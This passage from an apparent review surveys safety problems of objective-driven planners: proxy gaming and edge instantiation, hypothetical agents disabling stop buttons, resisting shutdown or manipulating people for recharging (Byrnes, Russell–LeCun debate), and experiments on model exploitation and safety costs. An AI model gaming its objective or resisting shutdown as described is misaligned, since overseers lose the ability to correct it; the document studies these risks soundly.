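If A and B were the only plans, the designers could fix the problem by raising the weight above 12.5, where the robot stops bumping the cook and leaves the soup on the counter. But C has a lower cost than both at every weight in the table, and A doesn't beat it until the weight passes 280. A weight that high also magnifies the network's errors on harmless plans. If the network mistakenly scores one at 0.002, its penalty is more than 0.56, and the robot would leave the soup on the counter instead.

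A hard limit of 0.01 rejects B no matter how good B is for the task. No finite weight can guarantee that in general. But the limit allows C, and the robot then chooses C because it ends closest to the goal. A limit below 0.001 would reject C, along with every harmless plan that the network scores above that limit. If no plan passes, the robot needs a fallback, and standing still isn't always safe.

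Designers also have to decide whether a limit applies to the average harm, the probability of a harmful event, or what may happen in any single run, a distinction made by Wang and colleagues. Suppose that one plan always causes a harm of 1, while another has a 0.5% chance of causing a harm of 100 and is otherwise harmless. Their average harms are 1 and 0.5, so a limit of 0.8 on average harm rejects the first plan and accepts the second, even though the second can cause 100 times as much harm in a single run. LeCun's slides allow planning for either the worst case or the average case, and that choice determines whether this limit rules out the second plan.

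### Edge instantiation in a planner

A search for low cost tends to find plans like C. This tendency is called edge instantiation, and it also led the agent in Arbital's example to flood the workplace when told to fill a cauldron.

Guardrails can fail because good plans often run right up against a limit. Suppose a guardrail keeps a robot arm at least 2 centimeters from people, and the shortest path to the cup goes past someone's face. Every extra centimeter of clearance lengthens the path, so the best plan passes at exactly 2 centimeters. The designer may have chosen 2 centimeters as a bare minimum, assuming the robot would usually keep further away, but the planner uses that minimum every time.

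More search also gives mistakes in the harm score more chances to matter. If the network misses one harmful plan in 1,000 and its misses are independent, the probability that it catches all of $n$ harmful plans is $(1-0.001)^n$, the formula that LeCun uses to argue against language models. This is about 74% for 300 harmful plans and about 5% for 3,000. Real misses are not independent, since a network that misses one plan probably misses similar ones, and a planner that finds one of these can adjust it to lower the cost function further.

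Russell argued that an optimizer pushes variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Suppose a household robot has ten minutes to divide between clearing the table and handling the dishes carefully. The family values each activity by the natural logarithm of the minutes spent on it, so the first minutes of each matter most. The robot's objective counts only clearing the table.

| Minutes clearing | Minutes on care | Robot's objective | Value to the family |
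|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

At first, optimizing the robot's objective helps the family too. Beyond five minutes, the objective keeps rising but the value to the family falls, and it falls fastest near the end. Going from 9 minutes to 9.99 raises the robot's objective by 0.10 and lowers the value to the family by 4.50. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed more generally in 2020 that if the things people care about compete for limited resources and the objective leaves some of them out, then under certain conditions optimizing it indefinitely makes people arbitrarily badly off. They also found that people can do better if they keep updating the objective, which assumes that the agent lets them.

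This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true objective, unhackable if an agent can never raise its expected proxy reward while lowering its expected true reward. A proxy can fail this standard even if it ranks individual plans in the same order as the true reward. Suppose three plans have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A gamble with a 45% chance of the best plan and a 55% chance of the worst has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 4.5. Switching from the gamble to the middle plan raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

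Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that value all policies equally. Other unhackable proxies can exist when the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from. This finite case covers a planner that compares a few hundred plans whose outcomes are certain. Its cost function only has to put those plans in the right order, but its designers don't know in advance which plans it will compare.

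### Searching less hard

If most of the damage comes from the last bit of optimization, one could stop the optimizer early. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to do this called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of plans that people consider reasonably safe, such as imitations of recorded human movements, and picks one at random from, say, the 10% with the lowest cost.

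Sampling at random from the best-scoring tenth of a distribution of plans limits the damage from a wrong cost function. Suppose one plan in 10,000 in the distribution is disastrous. Even if the cost function puts every disastrous plan in the best tenth, they make up only one plan in 1,000 there. A planner that always takes the lowest-cost plan has no such protection, because it picks a disastrous plan whenever one scores best.

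But the protection applies to a single choice, and an objective-driven agent replans constantly. A robot that chooses once a second makes 3,600 choices an hour, so a guarantee of at most one disaster per 1,000 choices still allows 3.6 disasters an hour. The designers could treat a whole task as one choice, but then the robot couldn't correct its plan along the way.

Like a quantilizer, the cross-entropy method keeps the best fraction of a random sample, but it then draws new plans around those and selects again. Even if each round sampled exactly from the best tenth of the previous one, a disastrous plan could become 10 times as likely after one round, 100 times after two and 1,000 after three. In practice the method fits a new bell curve in each round, so it can also reach plans that were very unlikely in the original distribution.

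### Byrnes on the intrinsic cost

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) is the most detailed critique of the drives in LeCun's intrinsic cost. Byrnes argues that some of the proposed drives push an agent away from human control, and that those meant to make it kind probably wouldn't work.

Hunger, pain and curiosity are his examples of harmful drives. Suppose an agent's cost rises as its battery runs down. If the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by persuading them to, or by arranging to recharge without permission. Similarly, an agent that avoids pain gains from controlling people who might hurt it, and a curious agent gains from not depending on people for new experiences.

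Byrnes thinks removing the three drives may not solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. He also argues against relying on treating the agent well, as people do with human employees, who feel hunger and pain too. Most people care about kindness and social norms for their own sake, whereas sociopaths, who also get hungry, may return kindness only while it benefits them.

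This part of the argument requires a badly written cost function, a world model that predicts whether people will recharge the agent, and an agent that takes into account costs that may be hours away.

LeCun didn't explain how to program the drives meant to make the agent kind, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

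Byrnes points out that an agent could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin so that they keep thanking it. He says that something like this seems likely, though not certain, and that nothing in the design clearly prevents it.

The deeper problem is that the network has to score situations unlike any it saw in training, and the agent's search picks those situations. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent finds that videos of happy people also get good scores, so it starts making its own. While editing them, it discovers that certain strange textures score better than any real person could. This is harmless until someone wants to turn off the video, which the agent has a reason to prevent.

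The critic, which learns to estimate future intrinsic costs, has the same problem with plans unlike anything the agent has done before. If it mistakenly gives such a plan a very low cost, a search for low-cost plans will tend to find it. Byrnes calls both cases adversarial out-of-distribution generalization. "Adversarial" normally refers to an attacker who looks for inputs that fool a network, but here the agent's own planner finds them.

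This part of the critique requires much weaker assumptions than the part about drives. It would apply even to the soup robot, which has no drives and no model of its off switch. Freezing the network doesn't help, because a frozen network keeps its blind spots and the planner can exploit them repeatedly. If the designers allowed retraining, they would have to protect the training process from the agent.

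Byrnes anticipates the objection that LeCun's article is a vision paper, in which every part is just a sketch. He compares it to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that covers in a few sentences whether the species will care about people. The comparison assumes that LeCun's design will lead to human-level AI, as LeCun himself predicts. Byrnes doesn't say that the problem is unsolvable, since human brains produce kindness somehow, and he works on it full time.

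### Leventov's repairs

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov (2023) replied that LeCun's design, whose hierarchical world model is called H-JEPA, might be safe with some changes. He also defended the idea of an agent with conflicting drives. People are torn between selfish and social motives all the time, and he suggested that a perfectly obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

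His main addition is an "Altruism Controller", a module that would keep statistics on how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms in the cost and how much from instrumental terms such as energy or resources. The normal balance depends on the kind of plan. For example, saving power may reasonably dominate when the agent chooses arm movements, but people's happiness should dominate when it plans a day. If a plan leans unusually far towards instrumental terms, or the situation is completely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure the part that proposes plans.

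This could catch a robot that hoards batteries. It is less suited to the case Byrnes worries about most, because a plan that fools the kindness network gets its low cost from the social terms. The videos of happy people would look to the controller like exceptionally kind behavior. The check for new situations might still catch them, but it would have to recognize that the situation is new, and the planner would have found that situation because the network handles it badly. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, and that the design is "not provably safe". He adds that the same is true of every other practical approach.

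He also suggests adding many separate modules to the critic, each checking whether plans meet human standards in a discipline such as ethics, physics or game theory. He says this would be much harder to do than to propose, partly because people disagree about the standards, and he isn't sure that a network could learn them from examples.

A commenter objected that the disagreement isn't the main obstacle, because even if only one person's opinion mattered, the commenter would have no idea what code to write. Leventov answered in another post by proposing to train the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model. That would at least give the programmers something concrete to do, but the agent's safety would then depend on how well a language model behaves, which LeCun's approach was meant to avoid.

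### What experiments with safety costs show

Researchers have built planners with safety costs, and the results are encouraging within limits. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, combined hard and soft guardrails in an agent that plans with a learned world model. The agent tries to maximize reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a budget. At each decision, its planner

1. draws a batch of plans, some at random and some from a learned policy,
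2. predicts each plan's reward and safety cost,
3. scales up the safety cost from the length of the plan to the length of a whole episode, and
4. keeps the plans whose scaled cost is within the budget.

If enough plans remain, it selects the ones with the highest reward, draws a new batch around them, and repeats. Another version selects plans by reward minus a weighted safety cost, where the weight depends on the safety costs the agent actually incurred in earlier episodes.

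According to the paper, the method achieves "nearly zero-cost performance" on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks with built-in safety costs. This shows that a planner can keep safety costs low while doing its task, even when its only input is camera images.

The planner can exceed its safety budget in two ways. When too few plans are within the budget, it continues with the plans that have the lowest safety cost, even if all of them exceed the budget. It also executes a plan it hasn't checked, drawn from a bell curve around the average of the best plans. If half of those plans go around a cup on the left and half on the right, their average goes through the cup, though later rounds of planning would normally settle on one side.

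In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) added an uncertainty penalty to the predicted safety cost $c$, so the planner uses $c + \kappa u$. In the simplest practical version, $u$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state. With $\kappa = 1$, an action tried 4 times gets a penalty of 0.5, and one tried 100 times gets 0.1. They proved that if the penalty is large enough to cover the world model's errors, any policy that keeps the inflated cost within the limit also keeps the real cost within it.

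The penalty in the proof was so cautious that it might leave no acceptable policy, so the method adjusts $\kappa$ after each episode. It raises $\kappa$ when the real safety cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The method broke no limits during training in simple grid worlds, and the paper reports fewer violations than earlier methods on harder tasks. But a run of safe episodes makes the agent less cautious, and it becomes more cautious again only after the safety cost has exceeded the limit. Learning from violations in this way is reasonable when the harm is a scraped wall, but not when it is a scalded toddler. The guarantee also covers only the cost function that the designers supplied. If $c$ is 0 for leaving soup within a toddler's reach, the agent can leave it there and still satisfy the constraint.

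Guardrails based on predictions don't always help language models either. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the consequences of an agent's proposed actions and block those it considered unsafe. They scored the agents on how well they followed safety rules in digital office tasks, how much of these tasks they completed, and how often they finished household tasks safely. Each table cell gives the score without the guardrail, then with it.

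| Agent | Follows safety rules (office) | Completes tasks (office) | Finishes safely (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

All four agents followed the office rules better, but only one finished more household tasks safely. When the guardrail only advised the agents, two of the four followed the office rules worse than with no guardrail. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the predictions, which suggests that the agents benefited from having to reconsider, regardless of the prediction.

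An objective-driven planner avoids part of this problem, as LeCun claims, because it adds the predicted harm directly to the cost and cannot disregard it. But Zhao and colleagues also found that predictors with good overall accuracy often miss risky cases, and the planner would share this problem. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time.

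In an October 2026 survey of 163 works, Wang and colleagues separate harms missing from the cost function from harms that it includes but the agent underestimates. Better predictions can fix the underestimates but not the omissions. For example, a cost that counts only collisions would still ignore excessive force, spills and dropped objects. Wang and colleagues conclude that SafeDreamer and the uncertainty penalty of Ma and colleagues provide evidence about the costs the researchers specified, but don't show that those costs cover every hazard in real use.

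This limitation is built into the experiments, because researchers using a benchmark such as Safety-Gymnasium grade the agent on the same safety cost that it learns to avoid. If the cost leaves out a hazard, so does the grade, and an agent that always chose plans like C would look perfectly safe. Even when the cost includes a harm, a record without violations doesn't rule out a risk of that harm. An agent with a 1% chance of a violation in each run has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without one.

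Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating a fixed set of candidate plans, all starting from the same point, in both the world model and an independent simulator or controlled test. Researchers could then count how many of the agent's top-ranked plans are hazardous. This would catch plan C if the independent test measures whether the toddler gets burned. The survey found no established protocol of this kind.

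## How hard latent planners actually search

A blind spot in a harm score does damage only if the planner finds a harmful plan that the score misses, which depends on how hard the planner searches. The classical arguments all assume a strong search (condition 4), but their proponents rarely said how strong. Researchers can roughly estimate search strength for planners that use learned world models, and several recent studies have checked whether the plans these planners find are as good as predicted.

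### Optimization power

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring a search by how unlikely a random choice would be to do at least as well. If a random plan does at least as well as the chosen plan with probability $p$, the search has an optimization power of $-\log_2 p$ bits. For example, if only one random plan in 1,024 has a cost as low as the chosen plan's, the optimization power is 10 bits.

A common setting for CEM draws 300 plans per round for 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total, and keeps the best 30 each round. Singh's *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) and Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) both use it. If the planner drew all 9,000 plans blindly, the best would be roughly a one-in-9,000 plan, which is about 13 bits.

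CEM does better than random sampling because each round builds on the last. Keeping exactly the best tenth of the plans gives $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of selection per round, so 30 rounds would add up to about 100 bits, equivalent to selecting one plan in 10³⁰.

The longer the plan, the less precisely those bits can specify it. A plan of five pushes, each with a rightward and an upward part, consists of ten numbers, and halving the range of all ten takes 10 bits. A search with 100 bits could therefore fix each number to about one part in 1,000. With 13 bits, it could only narrow each range to about 40% of its original width.

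In practice CEM usually falls well short of 100 useful bits, because it samples from a bell curve fitted to the best tenth and not from the best tenth itself. As Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020) describe in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, the curve usually treats each number in the plan separately, so it can't represent a rule such as "push harder only when pushing left". A single curve also can't represent two separate routes around an obstacle. And it narrows around the early winners, so if they all lie in a mediocre region, the later rounds only polish a mediocre plan. (On a smooth, bowl-shaped cost, the curve can narrow even faster than in the ideal calculation, but the extra bits go into decimal places.)

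Long plans make this worse. In a simulated task where the planner pushed a weight around an obstacle, Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that CEM's reward dropped sharply as the number of action dimensions rose from 2 to 20, while gradient-based planning held up. A gradient gives feedback on every part of every action, while CEM uses only each plan's total reward. But gradient-based planning got stuck when the obstacles were rigid, because the gradient changes abruptly at contact.

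### Plans that work only in the model

Both planners lower the predicted cost, and their optimization power counts for little if the predictions are wrong. Model exploitation is a planner's choice of actions that look good only because the world model predicts them wrongly. Agrawal and colleagues measured it with what they call the model-simulator gap. They took the plan that the planner had chosen, executed it in the simulator, and compared the real distance to the goal with the predicted one:

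$$\Delta = \lVert \Phi(o_H) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

Here $o_H$ is the image the simulator shows after the last action, and the encoder $\Phi$ turns that image into a latent state. A large positive gap means the plan is much worse than it looked.

On 50 maze trajectories that the model had not seen in training, the predicted distance fell steadily during gradient-based planning but the real distance did not, so the gap between them kept growing. With CEM, the two fell together and there was almost no gap.

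Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons why gradient-based planning does worse. Each small adjustment can move the plan further from the training recordings, where the model's errors are larger and add up from step to step. The predicted cost may also be a jagged function of the actions, since training rewards accurate predictions but doesn't constrain their gradients. A gradient planner can then get stuck in a local minimum that doesn't exist in the real world.

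They tried a remedy for each. For the unfamiliar states, they ran the planner, executed its plans in the simulator, and trained the model on what really happened. This obvious remedy mostly failed. Success did not change on two of three tasks, and the gap did not shrink.

For the jagged cost, they used adversarial training, which has the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_z,\, \delta_a} \lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2\right]$$

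where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the world model $f$. For each recorded step, the method calculates which small changes to the latent state ($\delta_z$) and the action ($\delta_a$) would most increase the prediction error. It applies them, within a fixed limit, and trains the model to predict the original next state anyway. That target is slightly false, because a different push really does move the block to a different place, which may be why large changes made planning worse. But small ones smoothed the cost and narrowed the gap, and they required no simulator.

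| Task (success rate, %) | Gradient-based, original model | Gradient-based, after adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a maze | 68 | 98 | 92 |
| Door between two rooms | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| T-shaped block | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Reaching with an arm | 42 | 76 | 66 |

On two further tasks, moving a rope and moving loose grains, the retrained model tied with CEM or came within a point of it. The methods differed more in planning time. On the T-shaped block, with one graphics processor, gradient-based planning took between seconds and a couple of minutes, while CEM took between a few minutes and more than half an hour. Another test used recordings of human movement, where each action has 48 numbers and a plan of 16 actions has 768, so even a full 100 bits would narrow each range by less than a tenth. On the longest predictions in that test, CEM did worse than gradient-based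 planning.

The limiting factor in these experiments was the slopes of the model's predictions. CEM's small gap is reassuring only for the maze where Agrawal and colleagues measured it, because CEM also exploits its world model in other settings.

### Missed plans and misjudged plans

When a planner fails, either it never tried a good plan or it tried one and ranked a bad plan above it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a simple way to tell these apart in *Search or Scoring?*. They took a short stretch of a recorded demonstration and used its last frame as the goal, so the recorded actions are a known solution. They then ran CEM on the same goal, and when it failed, they calculated the predicted cost of the known solution. If the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every plan CEM evaluated, the search missed it, which they call a search failure. Otherwise, a plan that doesn't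 work had a predicted cost no higher than that of one that does, which is a scoring failure.

They used world models that other researchers had released. The table covers the T-shaped block and Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. CEM evaluated 9,000 candidates per plan for the block and 4,500 for Metaworld. They also ran a search with four times as many candidates. JEPA-WM is similar to DINO-WM and also has a fixed image encoder.

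| Task | World model | Tasks solved | Failures | Of these, search failures | Solved with four times the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block | DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 34 | 29 | 70 |
| T-shaped block | JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 28 | 23 | 70 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 67 | 0 | 43 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 85 | 0 | 34 |

On the T-shaped block, the search limits the planner. CEM converged on plans with a higher predicted cost than a plan a demonstrator had performed. In one example, the demonstrated plan had a predicted cost of 0.091, and the best of the 900 recorded candidates had 0.33. A planner that had found a one-in-10³⁰ plan would be unlikely to do that much worse than a demonstration.

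On Metaworld the limit is the world model's dynamics, meaning its predictions of what actions do. The cost function itself was sound. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the images that the simulator really produced, it separated successes from failures very well, with a score of 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Applied to the predicted outcomes, the same function scored 0.54. The known solution, whose real cost is 0, had a predicted cost of about 0.58, while the plans CEM chose had about 0.32. Those plans really cost a median of 2.3 times as much as predicted. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks with each model but did not reliably solve more of them. (The gain from 27 to 34 could easily be chance.)

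On 168 new Metaworld tasks, ignoring the world model's predictions worked better than using them. Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 demonstration excerpts that started and ended in similar positions. Executing the excerpt with the lowest predicted cost solved at most 87 tasks, while executing the plain average of all 30, without a world model, solved 127.

Two of the tested world models, including V-JEPA 2-AC, had learned from recordings of real robots. In a simulated kitchen, all their failures were scoring failures. That test is weak, though, because a robot that stood still solved 69 of the 90 tasks, while the planners solved 75 and 80. All the tasks were short and simulated, and the method needs a known solution for each.

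### Longer searches on the same model

A more direct test is to run one planner for longer and watch the real outcome. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a hierarchical agent that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. Every level, from subgoals down to movements, uses gradient-based planning with up to 90 steps.

At 720 points along the way, they executed the plan as it stood after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps of adjustment. The real error (the squared latent distance from the subgoal) fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, so the last 60 steps made the plan slightly worse. The predicted error kept falling throughout, reaching about 7 after 90 steps. The difference between the two, which they call optimism, grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

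Their explanation takes one line of calculus. Write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its real cost minus the optimism, $C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$. The direction that lowers the predicted cost is then

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a)$$

Each search step partly improves the plan and partly makes the prediction less accurate. Early on, the real improvement is large. Once no real improvement is left, the planner can still lower the predicted cost by increasing the prediction error.

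The model still had some use. Liu and colleagues gave it eight candidate plans at a time from different sources and measured how well it ranked them using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one.

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation with real outcomes | How often the model picked the best | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the 90-step search | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 |
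| Movements from the training recordings | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 |
| A network trained to propose plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 |

Choosing the lowest predicted cost among eight search outputs nominally adds 3 bits of optimization power, but in practice it adds none, because it finds the best plan no more often than the 12.5% expected from picking at random. The model could still tell good plans from bad ones among familiar movements, but not in the regions where the search had looked for low costs.

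More search of the same kind didn't help the robot. Its success rate was 70% when the bottom level started from five times as many random plans, compared with 72% before. Replacing most of the search with proposed plans did help. Across three separately trained models, the full gradient search reached the goal 67.6% of the time and used about 131 trillion arithmetic operations per attempt. Taking five small gradient steps on the proposed plans and then ranking them with the same frozen world model reached the goal 89.1% of the time and used about 5 trillion. With one of the models, success peaked at 94.7% with two gradient steps and was lower, at 90.7%, with twenty.

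CEM has a similar problem when its samples look nothing like the training data. For a four-legged robot with eight joints, a draw from a bell curve is a set of unrelated commands, which *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu et al., 2026) calls "a twitch, not a gait". The model then has to predict the outcome of movements unlike any in its recordings. Across three world models and four tasks, planning over raw actions reached 87% of goals 20 steps away but only 42% of goals 80 steps away. When the same planner searched over learned "skills", short movements like those in the recordings, the figure at 80 steps rose to 62%. In a maze for the four-legged robot, success on goals two cells away rose from 0.4% to 38%. The gains appeared with all four sampling planners tested, so the limit in these tests was the model's dynamics for unfamiliar actions rather than the details of the search.

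### Good predictions with a bad distance

A planner can also fail when its predictions are good, because the latent distance is a poor measure of progress. Singh studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel on a task where an agent must reach a point in one of two rooms joined by a door. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Growing prediction error is an unlikely cause of the drop. Even 75 steps ahead, the error was only 19% of what one would get by assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead.

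The problem was the cost function, which measured latent distance to the goal. The average latent distance between two positions rose from 15.9 for pairs less than 20 units apart to 20.7 for pairs about 110 units apart, then fell to 19.9 for pairs more than 150 units apart. A planner far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving away. In 26 of the 37 failures at the longer distance, the agent ended farther from the goal than it had started.

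Singh then replaced the cost but kept the encoder, the world model and the search the same. One new cost used the agent's position, read out from the latent state, and another used a learned estimate of how many steps apart two frames were.

| Cost | Cost of crossing the wall, relative to an equal distance within a room | Goals reached at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.96 | 26% |
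| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 1.24 | 98% |

The estimated number of steps tracked straight-line distance less closely than the decoded position did, but it worked better for planning because the wall can make a nearby point slow to reach. The repair was less successful on the weights released by LeWorldModel's original developers, which gave less accurate predictions. With those weights, decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, while the step estimate raised it only to 34%. Singh's evidence comes from one simple environment and one training run per model.

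Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, compared planners on five tasks at five computing budgets, T1 to T5, which differ in the number of candidates and rounds. With LeWorldModel and an improved version of CEM, success on the T-shaped block fell from 86.0% at T1 to 25.1% at T5, presumably the smallest budget. On the other tasks, results were almost the same at T1, T2 and T3, so extra search helped little beyond a certain point.

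They also proved a bound on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best candidate. One part of the bound is zero when latent distances correlate perfectly with real distances, and the other is zero when the predictions are exact. A real model can be better on one measure and worse on the other. On the T-shaped block, DINO-WM's latent distances had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the real ones, against 0.13 for LeWorldModel's, but its prediction error was eight times as large. It succeeded less often, 51.7% against 63.9% averaged over the budgets. On the two-room task, DINO-WM had better distances and a smaller error, and it succeeded more often, 98.2% against 82.5%.

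Adding a training term that ties latent distances to real ones raised LeWorldModel's average success on every task by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points. The term uses the simulator's true state during training, and a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have access to that state.

The encoder can also limit planning. When Shi and colleagues trained a similar model on the T-shaped block in 24 color schemes, planning succeeded only 9.1% of the time. They then also trained the encoder so that each action could be recovered from the states before and after it, and success rose to 77.2% with the same planner.

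### Which problem grows

Most of these failures were harmless, such as a door left half open or a robot facing a wall. When a planner exploits its model's errors, the resulting plan doesn't do what the planner predicted. Such a plan seldom floods the workplace, though it can still hurt someone by accident if the model wrongly predicts an empty table. Edge instantiation requires an extreme plan that works, one that actually fills the cauldron at a low stated cost. Only a planner whose predictions hold up at the extremes can find such plans reliably.

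Better models therefore affect the two problems differently. Jia and colleagues proved a bound for a planner that picks the lowest predicted cost out of $N$ fixed candidates, with random prediction errors of typical size $\sigma$. On average, the chosen plan's real cost exceeds that of the best candidate by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Increasing the number of candidates from 9,000 to 36,000 raises this bound by about 7%, while halving the errors halves it.

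As a simplified example, suppose the real costs of random plans follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, and the model adds independent errors with a spread of $\sigma$. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. That plan's predicted advantage over an average plan is then part real and part model error, in the ratio of 1 to $\sigma^2$.

| Spread of errors, $\sigma$ | Best of 10,000 plans: real advantage | False advantage | Best of 100,000 plans: real advantage | False advantage |
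|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.04 | 4.4 | 0.04 |

With a bad model, searching ten times more mostly increases error, while with a good model nearly all of the extra search goes toward lowering the real cost. Improving the model at a fixed search budget more than doubles the real advantage, from 1.7 to 3.8. If the cost function leaves out something people care about, the real advantage is the part to worry about. In this calculation, model error and edge instantiation both grow with the search budget, but only edge instantiation grows as the model improves.

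Jia and colleagues ran something close to this experiment in reverse, keeping the T-shaped block, the tasks and the planner fixed while making the world model cruder by rounding off its internal numbers. With DINO-WM, scoring failures made up 22% of all failures at full precision, 80% at six bits and 100% at three. JEPA-WM tolerated more rounding, and scoring failures became the majority only at four bits. Improving a model should shift the balance the other way, towards failures that a bigger search can fix.

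The toy calculation underestimates exploitation in one respect, because it assumes that errors are equally large everywhere. Learned models are less accurate on unfamiliar plans, and a harder search goes further from familiar ones, as it did in the four-legged robot's maze. Better models may only move the region of bad predictions further from familiar plans. If so, exploitation could persist for a long time alongside extreme plans that do work.

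The remedies for exploitation also affect edge instantiation. Some keep the planner close to recorded behavior by averaging demonstrations, searching over learned skills or making only small changes to proposed plans. These should also make extreme plans rarer, much as a quantilizer does. Adversarial training instead brings the agent closer to what the classical arguments assume, because it makes the model reliable for plans slightly outside the recordings and cuts the computation needed for search to about a tenth.

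None of these studies reports a plan that met its stated cost in an extreme and harmful way. That is weak evidence that planners don't produce such plans, because the simulated rooms contain almost nothing a planner could damage, and the researchers counted a task as solved if the block or the robot ended in the right place. The closest case is Singh's agent, which moved away from its goal because its cost was actually lower there, so better predictions would not have stopped it.

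The classical arguments also depend on a search that can find detours. A plan to knock a stop button out of reach before pushing a block starts with a step that seems to make things worse, and these planners are bad at finding such plans. When Jia and colleagues asked one to reach a point on the far side of a wall with a single door, it solved 39 of 64 tasks and often never left its own side. In 19 of the 25 failures, a route through the door had a lower predicted cost than the plan it chose. They then replaced a third of the random plans in the first round of search with excerpts from demonstrations, without changing the world model, the cost or the number of evaluations, and the planner solved 59. A robot that has never reached for its stop button may likewise have missed a plan to do so that had a lower predicted cost than the one it chose.

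## Power-seeking theorems for planners with a limited horizon

Even a planner that finds a way to disable its stop button gains nothing by doing so unless something it cares about happens afterwards, within its horizon. This is condition 5, that the agent cares about results far enough ahead. LeCun raised the issue in a 2019 argument with Russell, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. The post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

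Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person acts, even though nobody gave the robot an instinct for survival. Russell had already told *Vanity Fair* that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

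LeCun answered that the drive ends with the task. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more use for staying on, and people can turn it off. He also said that

- only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective,
- designers could add new terms as problems came up,
- any machine is physically vulnerable, and
- a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

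Zador added that people would retaliate against a robot that attacked them, so attacking would seldom be its best plan. Russell replied that this changes the problem he had posed. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objective right, while Russell was not.

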